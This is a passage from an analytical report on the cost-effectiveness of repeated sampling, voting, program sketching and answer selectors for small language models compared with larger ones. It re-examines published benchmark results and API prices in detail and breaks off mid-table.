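It isn't clear why the two rows differ. The row with 10 solved may have used a weaker selector, in which case part of the improvement attributed to sketching in the headline came from voting. But in the paper's table of results on 100 problems, the same numbers of flat samples are listed as selected by voting. If voting was also used for the 19 problems, the same procedure solved 10 in one run and 13 in another, so a gap of a few problems is weak evidence that one method is better.

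The paper's grid of individual results raises the same difficulty. Jiang and colleagues list seven of the 19 problems as solved only by sketching, not by flat sampling at any budget. Nothing solved two others, so flat sampling could have solved at most 10. The row with 13 solved problems must therefore include at least three of the seven, which means ordinary samples could solve those three.

On the full benchmark, sketching has no advantage on Lite:

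| Inference method on Lite | Accuracy on HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 85.4% |
| First of 100 flat samples that runs | 81.7% |
| Voting over 100 flat samples | 92.7% |
| Sketching, 10 × 10, with the same voting | 92.1% |

The last two rows differ by one problem, 152 against 151 out of 164. Nearly all of the improvement came from running the programs and voting on their behaviour, and switching from ordinary samples to sketches added nothing overall. The companion paper also reports 95.1% for what appears to be the same voting procedure with 100 flat samples from Lite, so two runs of one method differed by more than the two methods did.

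How can sketching gain on the hard problems and still tie overall? The 19 problems belong to the 100-problem sample on which Jiang and colleagues tested smaller budgets. Assuming that the two sets of results come from the same runs, subtracting one from the other shows what happened on the remaining 81 problems:

| Candidates | Flat, 19 hard | Flat, other 81 | Sketching, 19 hard | Sketching, other 81 |
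|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 77 | 9 | 73 |
| 10 | 5 | 80 | 11 | 80 |
| 50 | 9 | 79 | 12 | 76 |
| 100 | 10 | 79 | 15 | 78 |

At 50 candidates, sketching solved three more of the hard problems and three fewer of the others, so it tied at 88 overall. It solved six more problems overall at 10 candidates and four more at 100. The advantage at 10 is perhaps the study's most useful result for someone restricted to Lite, because the 2 × 5 version also uses few tokens. But the gains don't rise steadily with budget. The 5 × 10 version solved three fewer problems than the 2 × 5 version, although it used about four times as many tokens.

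Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to variety among the candidates, but the row with one candidate is the hardest to explain this way. The 1 × 1 version produces only one program, so it has no variety, yet it solved nine of the hard problems, more than ten flat samples did. Perhaps naming a strategy and outlining a program helps Lite in the way that planning helps a person, or perhaps it moves the model away from a wrong first idea. The study can't separate these explanations. Jiang and colleagues had not yet measured whether sketching produces more distinct behaviours than flat sampling.

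### What happens at Google's actual prices?

Jiang and colleagues state that they used published Gemini rates, but the rates in their paper don't match the Google prices given earlier:

| Model | Input and output price in the paper | Google's list price | Single attempt, paper | Single attempt, list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.015 and $0.06 | $0.25 and $1.50 | $0.000023 | $0.00053 |
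| Flash | $0.075 and $0.30 | $0.50 and $3 | $0.00011 | $0.0011 |
| Pro | $1.25 and $5 | $2 and $12 | $0.0019 | $0.0042 |

The first two price columns are per million tokens. The last two apply those prices to 300 input and 300 output tokens, the study's token counts for one flat sample.

Google published its prices before the study appeared. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), Google's March launch announcement, gives the price for Lite, and Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* gives the price for Flash. Google Cloud's price list confirms both and gives the price for Pro.

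The prices that Jiang and colleagues used probably come from an older generation of models. In *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced prices of $0.075 and $0.30 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, exactly what the paper used for Gemini 3 Flash. Willison noted in *Updated production-ready Gemini models* that the input price of the Pro model at that time had been cut to $1.25, which the paper also used.

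The study understates the cost of an attempt by a factor of 23 for Lite, 9 for Flash and 2.2 for Pro, so the error favors the smallest model most. In the paper, single attempts by Lite, Flash and Pro cost in the ratio 1 : 5 : 83. At list prices, the ratio is 1 : 2 : 8. If all the prices had been too low by the same factor, the models' relative costs would not have changed. Google's discount for batch processing, for example, leaves them unchanged because it halves the price of all three models.

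This leaves much less room for extra sampling. At the paper's rates, five attempts by Lite cost the same as one by Flash, so a user could take a small vote for less than the price of an upgrade. At list prices, the price of one Flash attempt covers only two by Lite, and a majority vote needs at least three.

The sketching configurations can be repriced from the study's token counts. A 2 × 5 run, for example, uses 6,100 input and 3,500 output tokens to name strategies, write sketches and fill them. Generating the test inputs adds about 2,000 tokens, and the published costs fit an even split between input and output. At Lite's list prices, the total is:

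(7,100 × $0.25 + 4,500 × $1.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.0085

The next table repeats this calculation for the other configurations and compares each with one attempt by Flash.

| Configuration | Solved out of 19 | Cost at list prices | Multiple of Flash's cost, paper | Multiple of Flash's cost, list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, single attempt | 3 | $0.00053 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Flash, single attempt | 17 | $0.0011 | 1 | 1 |
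| Lite, sketching 1 × 1 | 9 | $0.0030 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Pro, single attempt | 17 | $0.0042 | 17 | 4 |
| Lite, sketching 2 × 5 | 11 | $0.0085 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| Lite, sketching 5 × 10 | 12 | $0.033 | 13 | 31 |
| Lite, voting over 100 flat samples | 13 | $0.054 | 21 | 52 |
| Lite, sketching 10 × 10 | 15 | $0.063 | 25 | 60 |

At list prices, a single attempt with Flash still dominates every sketching configuration on Lite, and by a wider margin. The 1 × 1 version costs almost three times as much as Flash, compared with only 15% more at the paper's rates.

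The comparison with Pro changes more. Pro's single attempt now dominates three of the four sketching configurations instead of one, and only the 1 × 1 version is still cheaper than Pro. The claim about Pro is therefore nearly true at the correct prices, although it was wrong at the paper's prices. Flash still matches Pro on the 19 problems, but it is now cheaper by a factor of 4 instead of 17.

Repricing barely changes comparisons within Lite, because it multiplies all of Lite's costs by roughly the same amount. The 2 × 5 version still costs about a third as much as 50 flat samples. Sketching keeps whatever advantage it had for a user who can't switch from Lite, but the absolute amounts are no longer negligible. A million problems with the 10 × 10 version would cost about $63,000 instead of $2,800.

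Google has since replaced these models with newer ones, and the price gap between the two lower tiers is still small. Google charges $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and an introductory $0.75 and $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026. At equal token counts, an attempt with Flash costs 1.6 times as much as one with Flash-Lite. After the introductory price ends, it will cost 3.2 times as much.

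### The missing reasoning tokens

All of these costs, including the corrected ones, are based on an assumed 300 output tokens per flat sample for every model, about the length of a short program. The paper's token breakdown shows no entry for hidden reasoning. According to Google, users can't fully switch off reasoning on any of the three models. The low setting reduces reasoning tokens, but the paper doesn't report how many remained.

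The usage data for Pro may not have shown its reasoning tokens. In *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the model's reasoning token count is missing at the low setting, which the study used, but appears at medium and high.

Hidden reasoning could overturn the result if it made Flash expensive enough. The assumption most favourable to Lite is that Flash reasons before answering and Lite does not. In that case, at list prices, Flash could use about 630 reasoning tokens before it cost as much as the 1 × 1 version, about 2,500 for the 2 × 5 version and about 20,800 for the 10 × 10 version. At the paper's rates, 55 tokens would have been enough to stop Flash dominating the 1 × 1 version.

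Flash can reason at length, as it did on the lottery problem described earlier, but it should need far fewer tokens for a short coding exercise at the low setting. Lite also reasons, and sketching calls it many times. If every call used the same number of reasoning tokens, counting them would widen Flash's lead at list prices, because even the 1 × 1 version needs at least three Lite calls, each at half of Flash's price. Flash therefore probably still dominates the larger sketching configurations, but whether it dominates the smallest one depends on token counts that the study doesn't give.

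### Why did sketching lower Flash's score?

On the 19 hard problems, Flash solved 17 in a single attempt but only 14 with 10 × 10 sketching, which cost about 125 times as much. Lite solved 15 with the same sketching method.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of each model's first idea. Flat sampling uses each strategy about as often as the model favours it, so if Flash favours a sound approach 90% of the time, about 90 of 100 programs will use it. Sketching divides the 100 programs equally among ten strategies, so only ten use that approach and the other 90 use approaches Flash would rarely have chosen.

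Whether it helps to move a model away from its usual strategy depends on how good that strategy is. In an invented example, a strong model's usual strategy produces a correct program 95% of the time and its alternatives 60%, so forcing it to use the alternatives makes its programs worse. If a weak model's usual strategy works 10% of the time on a hard problem and its alternatives 40%, forcing the switch makes its programs better. Jiang and colleagues conclude that sketching helps only when a model's usual strategy is often wrong and the model can also produce a better one.

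Voting can hide some of the damage, because correct programs fall into the same group whatever their strategy. It fails when many of the unfamiliar programs make the same mistake, such as returning the same wrong result for an empty list, and outnumber the correct ones.

The selector can't be the whole explanation, because sketching produced worse programs even without a vote. Jiang and colleagues also tested Flash on 50 problems from the benchmark, where a single ordinary attempt solved 48. The 1 × 1 version of sketching, which produces only one program and so has nothing to vote on, solved 40. With more candidates, sketching solved 45 and then 47.

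This may be because the prompt for filling in a sketch forbids the model to change the sketch's structure. When writing a program normally, the model can add a check or switch to a different loop partway through. Here it can only choose the missing expressions, so a flaw in the sketch carries over to every program made from it, which means ten candidates per sketch in the 10 × 10 version.

Although sketching hurt Flash on the hard problems, it did not change Flash's score on the full benchmark, which was 96.3% both with a single attempt and with 10 × 10 sketching. If the results come from the same runs, Flash must have offset the three problems it lost among the 19 with three gains among the other 145. With sketching, Pro fell from 17 to 16 on the hard problems, but across the benchmark it got 152 of the 155 problems it completed right, compared with 151 without it. These small, mixed changes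 are weak evidence of lasting harm, but they give a user no reason to pay 125 times as much.

Ordinary random sampling can also make a strong model less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that Flash scored 95.2% on MBPP+ with a single attempt, but only 91.0% to 92.3% when voting over 50 flat samples at the medium and high reasoning settings. Even the first valid sample at temperature 0.8 was correct only about 93% of the time, so much of the loss came from the random sampling itself. At the low setting, voting roughly matched the single attempt. The comparison is imperfect because all three settings were compared with the same stored single attempt, and there is no record of which setting produced it.

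## Why does extra sampling on a small model stop paying?

Extra samples raise accuracy only on problems that the small model sometimes gets right, and only if the selector picks a right answer. Each extra sample costs about as much as the first but usually adds less accuracy. At some point, which for some tasks is as early as the second sample, the money is better spent on one call to a larger model.

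### Problems the model almost never solves

Let p be the chance that one sample is right on a given problem. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the average chance of at least one success:

coverage after k samples = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average has to run over problems, because p differs greatly between them. Suppose a small model has p = 0.3 on half the problems in a benchmark and p = 0 on the other half. A single sample is right 15% of the time, but that average gives a poor forecast of what more samples will do:

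| Samples | Actual coverage | Coverage if every problem had p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 48.6% | 80.3% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 96.1% |

The second sample adds 10.5 percentage points of coverage, and the tenth adds 0.6. Coverage can't exceed 50% with any number of samples, because the model has no chance of solving the other half of the problems.

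Real benchmarks show the same gap between the forecast and the result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed samples from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, 27% of the model's samples for a problem were correct. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples each would give 96% coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

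With 10,000 samples per problem, coverage on the same benchmark reached 98%, so very few problems had p = 0. But a problem with p = 0.001 needs about 700 samples for an even chance of at least one success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows how slowly coverage rises when p varies across problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The uncovered share then shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where α is smaller if more problems have p near zero. With α = 0.5, each halving of the uncovered share takes four times as many samples. If every problem had p = 0.3, each halving would take only two more samples.

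Adding samples from a second small model helps only a little, because small models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B across the MATH problems. In a test with a simulated checker, mixing the two models' samples added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were independent.

### Samples that repeat one approach

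Flat samples tend to repeat the model's most likely approach, a problem sketching was designed to solve. In their study of voting on program behaviour, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 samples per problem from each of three Gemini models and grouped the programs by their outputs. On average, each problem had only 1.2 to 1.5 groups, and the largest held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs.

These figures show that 50 samples give a selector very few distinct behaviours to choose from. They don't fully support the conclusion for which the sketching paper cites them, that sampling varies a program's wording but not its structure. The models solved nearly all of these problems, and correct programs behave alike whatever algorithm they use, so a hash table and a sort would fall into the same group. Behaviour varied more on the problems where the selector missed an available correct program, with an average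 of 26 programs in the largest group.

Mathematics answers vary more but are still concentrated. Bay and Yearick examined 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On the median problem, the answers were as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 13 values.

The coverage formula already accounts for a model repeating the same mistake. If the model nearly always takes the same wrong approach to a problem, its p on that problem is close to zero, and drawing more independent samples doesn't raise it. Running the model again later doesn't help either. Bay and Yearick found that each problem's success rate barely changed across five separate sampling sessions. Raising p requires changing something else, such as the prompt.

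### Majority voting and the most common answer

Accuracy is coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) times conversion (the share of those problems where the final answer is correct), and more samples can raise coverage while lowering conversion. With one sample there is nothing to choose, so conversion is 100%. In the MATH-500 data, one sample was right about 27% of the time. With 256 samples, coverage was 88%, but a majority vote was right on only 45% of problems, so conversion fell to about 51%. Coverage more than tripled while accuracy rose by two thirds, and the vote gained little after about 64 samples.

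A vote stops improving because, as samples are added, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the most probable answer wins. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30%. A large vote will almost always pick it if no wrong answer is above 10%, but will almost always be wrong if one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, even though a single sample would be right 30% of the time.

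Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as the vote grows. Consider questions with two possible answers, half of them with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.45. One sample is right 67.5% of the time, and a vote over five samples is right 69.9% of the time because it fixes most errors on the easy half. A vote over 101 samples is right only about 58% of the time because it picks the wrong answer more often on the other half, where that answer is slightly more likely in each sample. As the vote grows further, accuracy approaches 50%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of votes between two answers, covers cases where accuracy changes direction infinitely many times.

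Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were rarer but larger than the losses. Voting pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%, so a question the model gets right in 20% of single samples can lose only 20 points, while one it gets right in 40% can gain 60.

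A gain of 2.7 points for 64 times the cost is a poor return, so Bahuguna tried to vote only on questions where it would help, using agreement among the first few samples to choose them. Agreement did not identify the right questions. Even where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and for Llama only 28.6%. Submitting the most common answer when the first eight samples agreed, and voting over 64 otherwise, saved some computation but was no more accurate than always voting over 64.

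Voting also helps little with very few samples. Two samples either agree or tie, so if ties go to the first answer, the result is the same as a single attempt, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* Larger votes need more samples when the right answer's lead over the runner-up, Δ, is small. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number needed in the worst case grows as 1/Δ². A lead of 30 percentage points calls for roughly ten samples, a lead of 10 points for a hundred, and a lead of one point for ten thousand.

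For a buyer, the ceiling on voting matters most when it is below the larger model's single-attempt accuracy. This happened with Meta's Llama-3 models in Brown and colleagues' large sampling runs. On GSM8K, voting with the 8B model levelled off at 87%, while one sample from the 70B model was right 93% of the time. On MATH, the figures were about 43% and 48%. Voting with the 8B model could not have matched the 70B model's accuracy on either benchmark, however cheap its samples were.

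### Tests that accept wrong answers

A test can find a right answer that the model gives only rarely, so the most common answer no longer sets the limit. But most tests let some wrong answers through. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, and the user submits the first answer that passes. A sample is right and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Therefore:

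chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this is 0.3 / 0.37, or about 81%. The number of samples does not appear in the formula, because the test is just as likely to be fooled on the hundredth sample as on the first. More samples only make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar multiplies the two probabilities to get the accuracy after k samples:

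accuracy = [p / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^k], where s = p + (1 − p)f

For the same p and f, this gives:

| Samples allowed | Coverage | Accuracy | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 48.9% | 96% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 73.0% | 88% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 80.3% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 81.1% | 81% |

For the first few samples, the imperfect test is almost as good as a perfect one. By the tenth sample, little of the possible gain remains.

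On harder problems, an answer that passes the same test is much less likely to be right. At p = 0.01, only 9% of accepted answers are right, and at p = 0 none are. In the earlier benchmark, where half the problems have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0, coverage approaches 50% and conversion approaches 81%, so accuracy can't exceed 40.5%. If the user keeps sampling, every problem eventually gets an answer that passes the test, and about 60% of these answers are wrong.

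### The experiments of Stroebl and colleagues

Stroebl and colleagues argued in 2024 that this ceiling exists. To test the argument, they selected answers using the ordinary tests from HumanEval and MBPP, then checked whether those answers were correct using the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They collected at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models including GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and Cohere's Command models.

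The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Some models' accepted programs were right less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples would have let them match it. For example, the small model CodeGen-6B was asked to return only the positive numbers in a list. One of its programs also rounded the numbers down to integers, and it passed because the ordinary tests contained only integers.

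Much of the effect comes from coding problems whose tests are poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. More thorough tests would raise the maximum accuracy that extra sampling can reach. But people wrote these tests, and Stroebl and colleagues expect tests written by a model to cause further trouble, such as rejecting correct programs.

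They also asked how many attempts to allow when submitting a wrong answer does harm. In a simplified model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. For every 100 problems, these values give:

| Attempt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems still without an answer |
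|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |

The first attempt settles most of the easy problems, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The third attempt adds more wrong answers than right ones, so if the loss from a wrong answer equals the gain from a right one, the user should stop after two attempts, even if samples are free. In the real sampling data, when the loss from a wrong answer was four times the gain from a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. If wrong answers did no harm, further attempts would still raise accuracy up to the ceiling.

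### What later work has found about selectors

Iyengar's 2026 study supports the ceiling and finds that f also depends on the model that generates the answers. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar confusingly presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, whose plots show *weaker* models with more wrong answers among those accepted. Both results can hold because Iyengar measures a share of wrong answers, while Stroebl and colleagues measure a share of accepted answers. If a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, its accepted answers are right 88% of the time. If a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, its accepted answers are right 97% of the time. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted answers are still more reliable. A user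 who switches models should therefore measure f again.

When the selector is another language model, asking several judges can reduce its errors, but the results were mixed in Iyengar's analysis of eight judge models. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using a majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the nine calls rejected more wrong answers and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples per question. More checking helps when judges make different mistakes, and a user can find out whether they do only by testing them on problems with known answers.

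Submitting the highest-scoring candidate, rather than any that passes, also worked better on some tasks than on others. Selecting answers by their scores from Weaver, which combines many imperfect judges and scoring models, gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% using the judges alone. On GPQA, it gave only about 43%, less than a single judge call achieved.

### The break-even rule

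Suppose one call to the larger model costs as much as R calls to the small one, and selecting an answer from the samples costs as much as c small calls. The small model can then draw at most R − c samples before it costs more than the larger model. It can replace the larger model without losing accuracy only if it reaches the same accuracy within that many samples.

If one attempt by the large model costs R times as much as one by the small model, taking fewer than R samples from the small model can still be worthwhile, even if the result is less accurate than the large model's. But it must be more accurate than spending the same amount on single attempts, with a random share of questions sent to the large model and the rest to the small one. If choosing among the samples costs nothing, k samples must therefore close more than (k − 1)/(R − 1) of the accuracy gap between the two models. At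 R = 8, three samples must close more than two sevenths of the gap.

For the Gemini models in the sketching study, R at equal token counts and Google's list prices was about 2 for Flash against Lite and 8 for Pro against Lite. At the rates the study used, also at equal token counts, R was 83 for Pro against Lite. The next table shows the p that the small model needs to match the larger one within R calls, assuming that the larger model is right 90% of the time and that all problems are equally hard for the small one. The voting figures assume two possible answers and use seven samples at R = 8 to avoid ties.

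| R | Perfect test at no cost | Perfect judge costing one call | Majority vote at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 25% | 28% | 72% |
| 83 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 57% |

R = 2 leaves almost no room for extra sampling. Voting over two answers doesn't improve accuracy, and a judge uses up the second call. Yang and colleagues note that a judgment can cost as much as another answer, because the judge may also reason at length. Extra sampling helps only if there is a free test and the small model is already right on two thirds of its attempts.

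At R = 8, a good test makes a weak model competitive, but a vote still needs a fairly strong one. At R = 83, a model that is right once in 37 attempts could match the larger model with a perfect test. The vote's requirement never falls below 50%, however large R is. (It can be lower when wrong answers are scattered over many values.)

Assuming that all problems are equally hard makes the small model look better than it is. On the benchmark where half the problems have p = 0, with a free test that accepts a tenth of wrong answers, its accuracy is 24.5% at R = 2, 39.5% at R = 8 and 40.5% at R = 83. Making the larger model about ten times more expensive, from R = 8 to R = 83, therefore raises the small model's accuracy by only one point. In the sketching study, Jiang and colleagues found that 100 flat samples from Lite solved fewer of the 19 hard problems than one attempt by Flash or Pro, so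 flat sampling could not have broken even with Pro at either price ratio.

In the Llama-3 results on MATH, whether extra sampling is worthwhile depends on how the final answer is selected. By Iyengar's estimate, one sample from the 70B model takes as much computation as 7.8 from the 8B model. The 8B model's coverage was 27% after one sample and 61% after ten. Since each sample adds less coverage than the one before, seven must cover at least 49%, slightly more than the 48% that one 70B sample gets right. With a perfect checker that required no computation, the 8B model would therefore at least match the 70B model for the same computation. With voting, it never does, because its accuracy levels off at about 43%.

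The price ratio between models also matters. In tests on competitive programming problems with real public tests, Iyengar varied how steeply price rises with model size. When a 70B sample cost up to three or four times as much as an 8B sample, always using the strongest model was the best policy at every budget. With steeper prices, that policy scored 0.9 points lower on average than the best choice for each budget, mainly because some budgets were too small for even one sample from the strongest model.

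Extra sampling on a small model is therefore the better choice if the model has a reasonable chance of solving most of the problems that the larger model solves, and if a cheap check rejects nearly all of its wrong answers before the number of samples reaches R. Code with thorough tests and formal proofs can meet these conditions. On SWE-bench in 2024, five attempts were enough for the cheap DeepSeek model. Open-ended writing and hard science questions rarely have such a check.

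Testing each sample as it is generated gives the small model a further advantage, because the user can stop at the first answer that passes and so pays for the average number of samples, not the maximum. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the first accepted answer takes 2.7 samples on average, so at R = 8 the user gets 81% accuracy for a third of the price of a larger call. Problems the small model never solves (p = 0) are the most expensive, because it takes ten samples on average before a wrong answer passes.

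## Has a small model with extra computation beaten a larger one?

Yes, but seldom when the comparison includes everything a buyer pays for. The best-known positive results, from 2024, mostly measure computation in FLOPs (arithmetic operations) and leave out the cost of choosing among answers. SELF-POT, a benchmark from October 2026, counts the dollar cost of every model call and compares five low-cost models with Claude Opus 5.5. One of the five matched Opus at programming, but it did so in a single attempt. In mathematics and two kinds of agent task, no tested use of extra computation brought a low-cost model up to Opus's accuracy.

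### The results from 2024

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The larger model answered each problem once. The small model, which they had trained further for the purpose, either revised its answers repeatedly or searched for a solution step by step while another trained model scored the steps. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them and used the best method for each level.

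Their cost measure includes the computation for training. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token of training text, and generating takes about 2 per parameter for each token of output. A model with M times as many parameters therefore needs M times as much computation for both. Snell and colleagues let the small model spend the whole difference on answering. For each attempt by the larger model, this allows it:

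attempts by the small model = M + 3(M − 1) / r

Here r is the number of tokens the model will generate over its working life, divided by the number of tokens in its training text. With M = 14, the three values of r in the study give:

| Tokens generated per training token | Small-model attempts per large-model attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

When a model will generate little text, training accounts for most of the total computation, and the small model can make hundreds of attempts. Giving the small model extra computation was then generally a better use of FLOPs than training a larger model, except on the hardest problems. When a model will generate far more text than it was trained on, the small model kept its advantage only on easier problems, and the larger model was better on hard ones. On the hardest fifth of the problems, the small model made little progress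 with any method.

The last row best matches a buyer's situation. Someone who pays per token benefits from a small model's cheaper training only as far as the provider's price reflects it. If prices were proportional to size, the buyer could get 14 attempts from the small model for the price of one from the larger model. For buyers, the study therefore supports extra computation mainly on problems that the small model already solves fairly often.

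Even this evidence leaves out the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem from the small model for this purpose, eight times the largest budget in their search experiments. For the comparison with the larger model, they also used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty, which a real user could not do.

Brown and colleagues found that the winner depends on the task. For any fixed number of FLOPs, Llama-3 8B had higher coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) than Llama-3 70B on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, which contains mathematics problems written for a proof checker. On CodeContests, which contains competitive programming problems, the 70B model almost always had higher coverage for the same FLOPs. The 8B model's higher coverage gave it higher accuracy only on MiniF2F, where the proof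 checker identifies the correct answers. On GSM8K and MATH, voting among the 8B model's answers never matched the accuracy of one 70B attempt.

Their SWE-bench comparison, which used a subset of 300 bug reports, is stronger evidence for a buyer because it is in dollars:

| Model | Attempts | Bugs fixed | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $0.036 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $0.13 |
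| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $0.17 |

The price gap made this possible. One attempt by GPT-4o cost 18 times as much as one by DeepSeek, and one by Sonnet cost 24 times as much, so five attempts by DeepSeek still cost less than one by either. This cost advantage shrinks with more attempts. With 250 attempts, DeepSeek fixed 56% of the bugs, while the best published single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But at the same price per attempt, 250 attempts would cost $1.80 per bug, more than ten times the cost of one attempt by Sonnet.

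This comparison used the benchmark's own tests to choose among DeepSeek's attempts, and the same tests decide whether a bug counts as fixed. The 29.6% is therefore coverage, the share of bugs that DeepSeek fixed at least once in five attempts. A developer with a new bug may have no test that can identify the right fix. Without such tests, a selector would have to pick a correct fix for 81% of the covered bugs to match GPT-4o, and for 90% to match Sonnet. Picking at random would succeed for about 54% of them, since a single DeepSeek attempt fixed 15.9% of all the bugs.

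Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, compared the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 34-billion-parameter (34B) versions of Llemma, an open-weight mathematics model. Both models sampled many solutions to problems from MATH and GSM8K, and a reward model scored the solutions. The 7B model needed about half as many FLOPs as the 34B model to reach similar accuracy. On MATH, it was more accurate than the 34B model at equal FLOPs until it had drawn 128 samples, by which point its accuracy was levelling off.

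They also introduced REBASE, a search method that gives more of the computation to partial solutions with high scores. With REBASE and 32 solutions per problem, the 7B model solved 46.8% of the MATH problems. The 34B model solved 46.7% with 64 ordinary samples, using eight times as many FLOPs. With REBASE, the 34B model solved 49.2%, using almost five times the FLOPs of the 7B model. Part of the small model's success therefore came from the better search method, which also helped the larger model.

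The published FLOPs appear to leave out the reward model, which had 34 billion parameters. For ordinary sampling, they are enough to generate about 280 tokens per solution with either Llemma model, a plausible length for the solution alone. Scoring a token with a 34B model takes about as many FLOPs as generating one with it, so including the scoring would multiply the 7B model's computation by almost six but only double the 34B model's. At equal accuracy, the 7B model would then need about 50% more computation than the 34B model instead of half as much. Its extra cost in dollars would probably be smaller, because providers charge less for reading text than for generating it.

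### From FLOPs to dollars

A count of arithmetic operations also leaves out the work of moving data. To generate each token, a chip must read the model's parameters and stored data about all the text so far, and reading these from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. A small model has fewer parameters to read, but its stored data may not shrink in proportion, and every additional sample or longer line of reasoning adds to it. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises the studies of Snell, Brown, Wu and their colleagues for largely overlooking this bottleneck. Yang and colleagues, who developed SELF-POT, say the *Kinetics* results show that small models lose much of their apparent advantage once memory access is counted, if they draw many samples or reason at length.

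Repeated sampling can also reduce memory traffic. Brown and colleagues point out that a chip can generate many answers to one prompt at once, reusing the prompt's stored data. A service built for repeated sampling could therefore be cheaper to run than one handling the same number of separate chat requests. People who run their own hardware can benefit directly, but API customers benefit only if the provider lowers its prices. Discounts for cached input apply to the prompt but not to the sampled answers.

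Later work that measures computation in FLOPs has strengthened the case for small models, but it still assumes that selecting the correct answer is free. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what size of model a developer should train if users will sample from it repeatedly. They fitted formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters, giving smaller models more samples so that all had the same computation for answering. The best choice was a much smaller model than standard rules recommend, trained on far more text, and further training runs supported the prediction. But they scored the models by coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. The result is therefore useful to a developer whose users have a reliable check, but much less useful for tasks where someone must pay for one.

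### Small models priced in dollars

Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, report a case in which a small model saved money. They ran Llama 3.2 3B, which fits on a desktop graphics card, on their own hardware and took a majority vote over its answers to each GSM8K problem. They compared this with a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to each problem.

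| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one sample | 72% | $0.03 |
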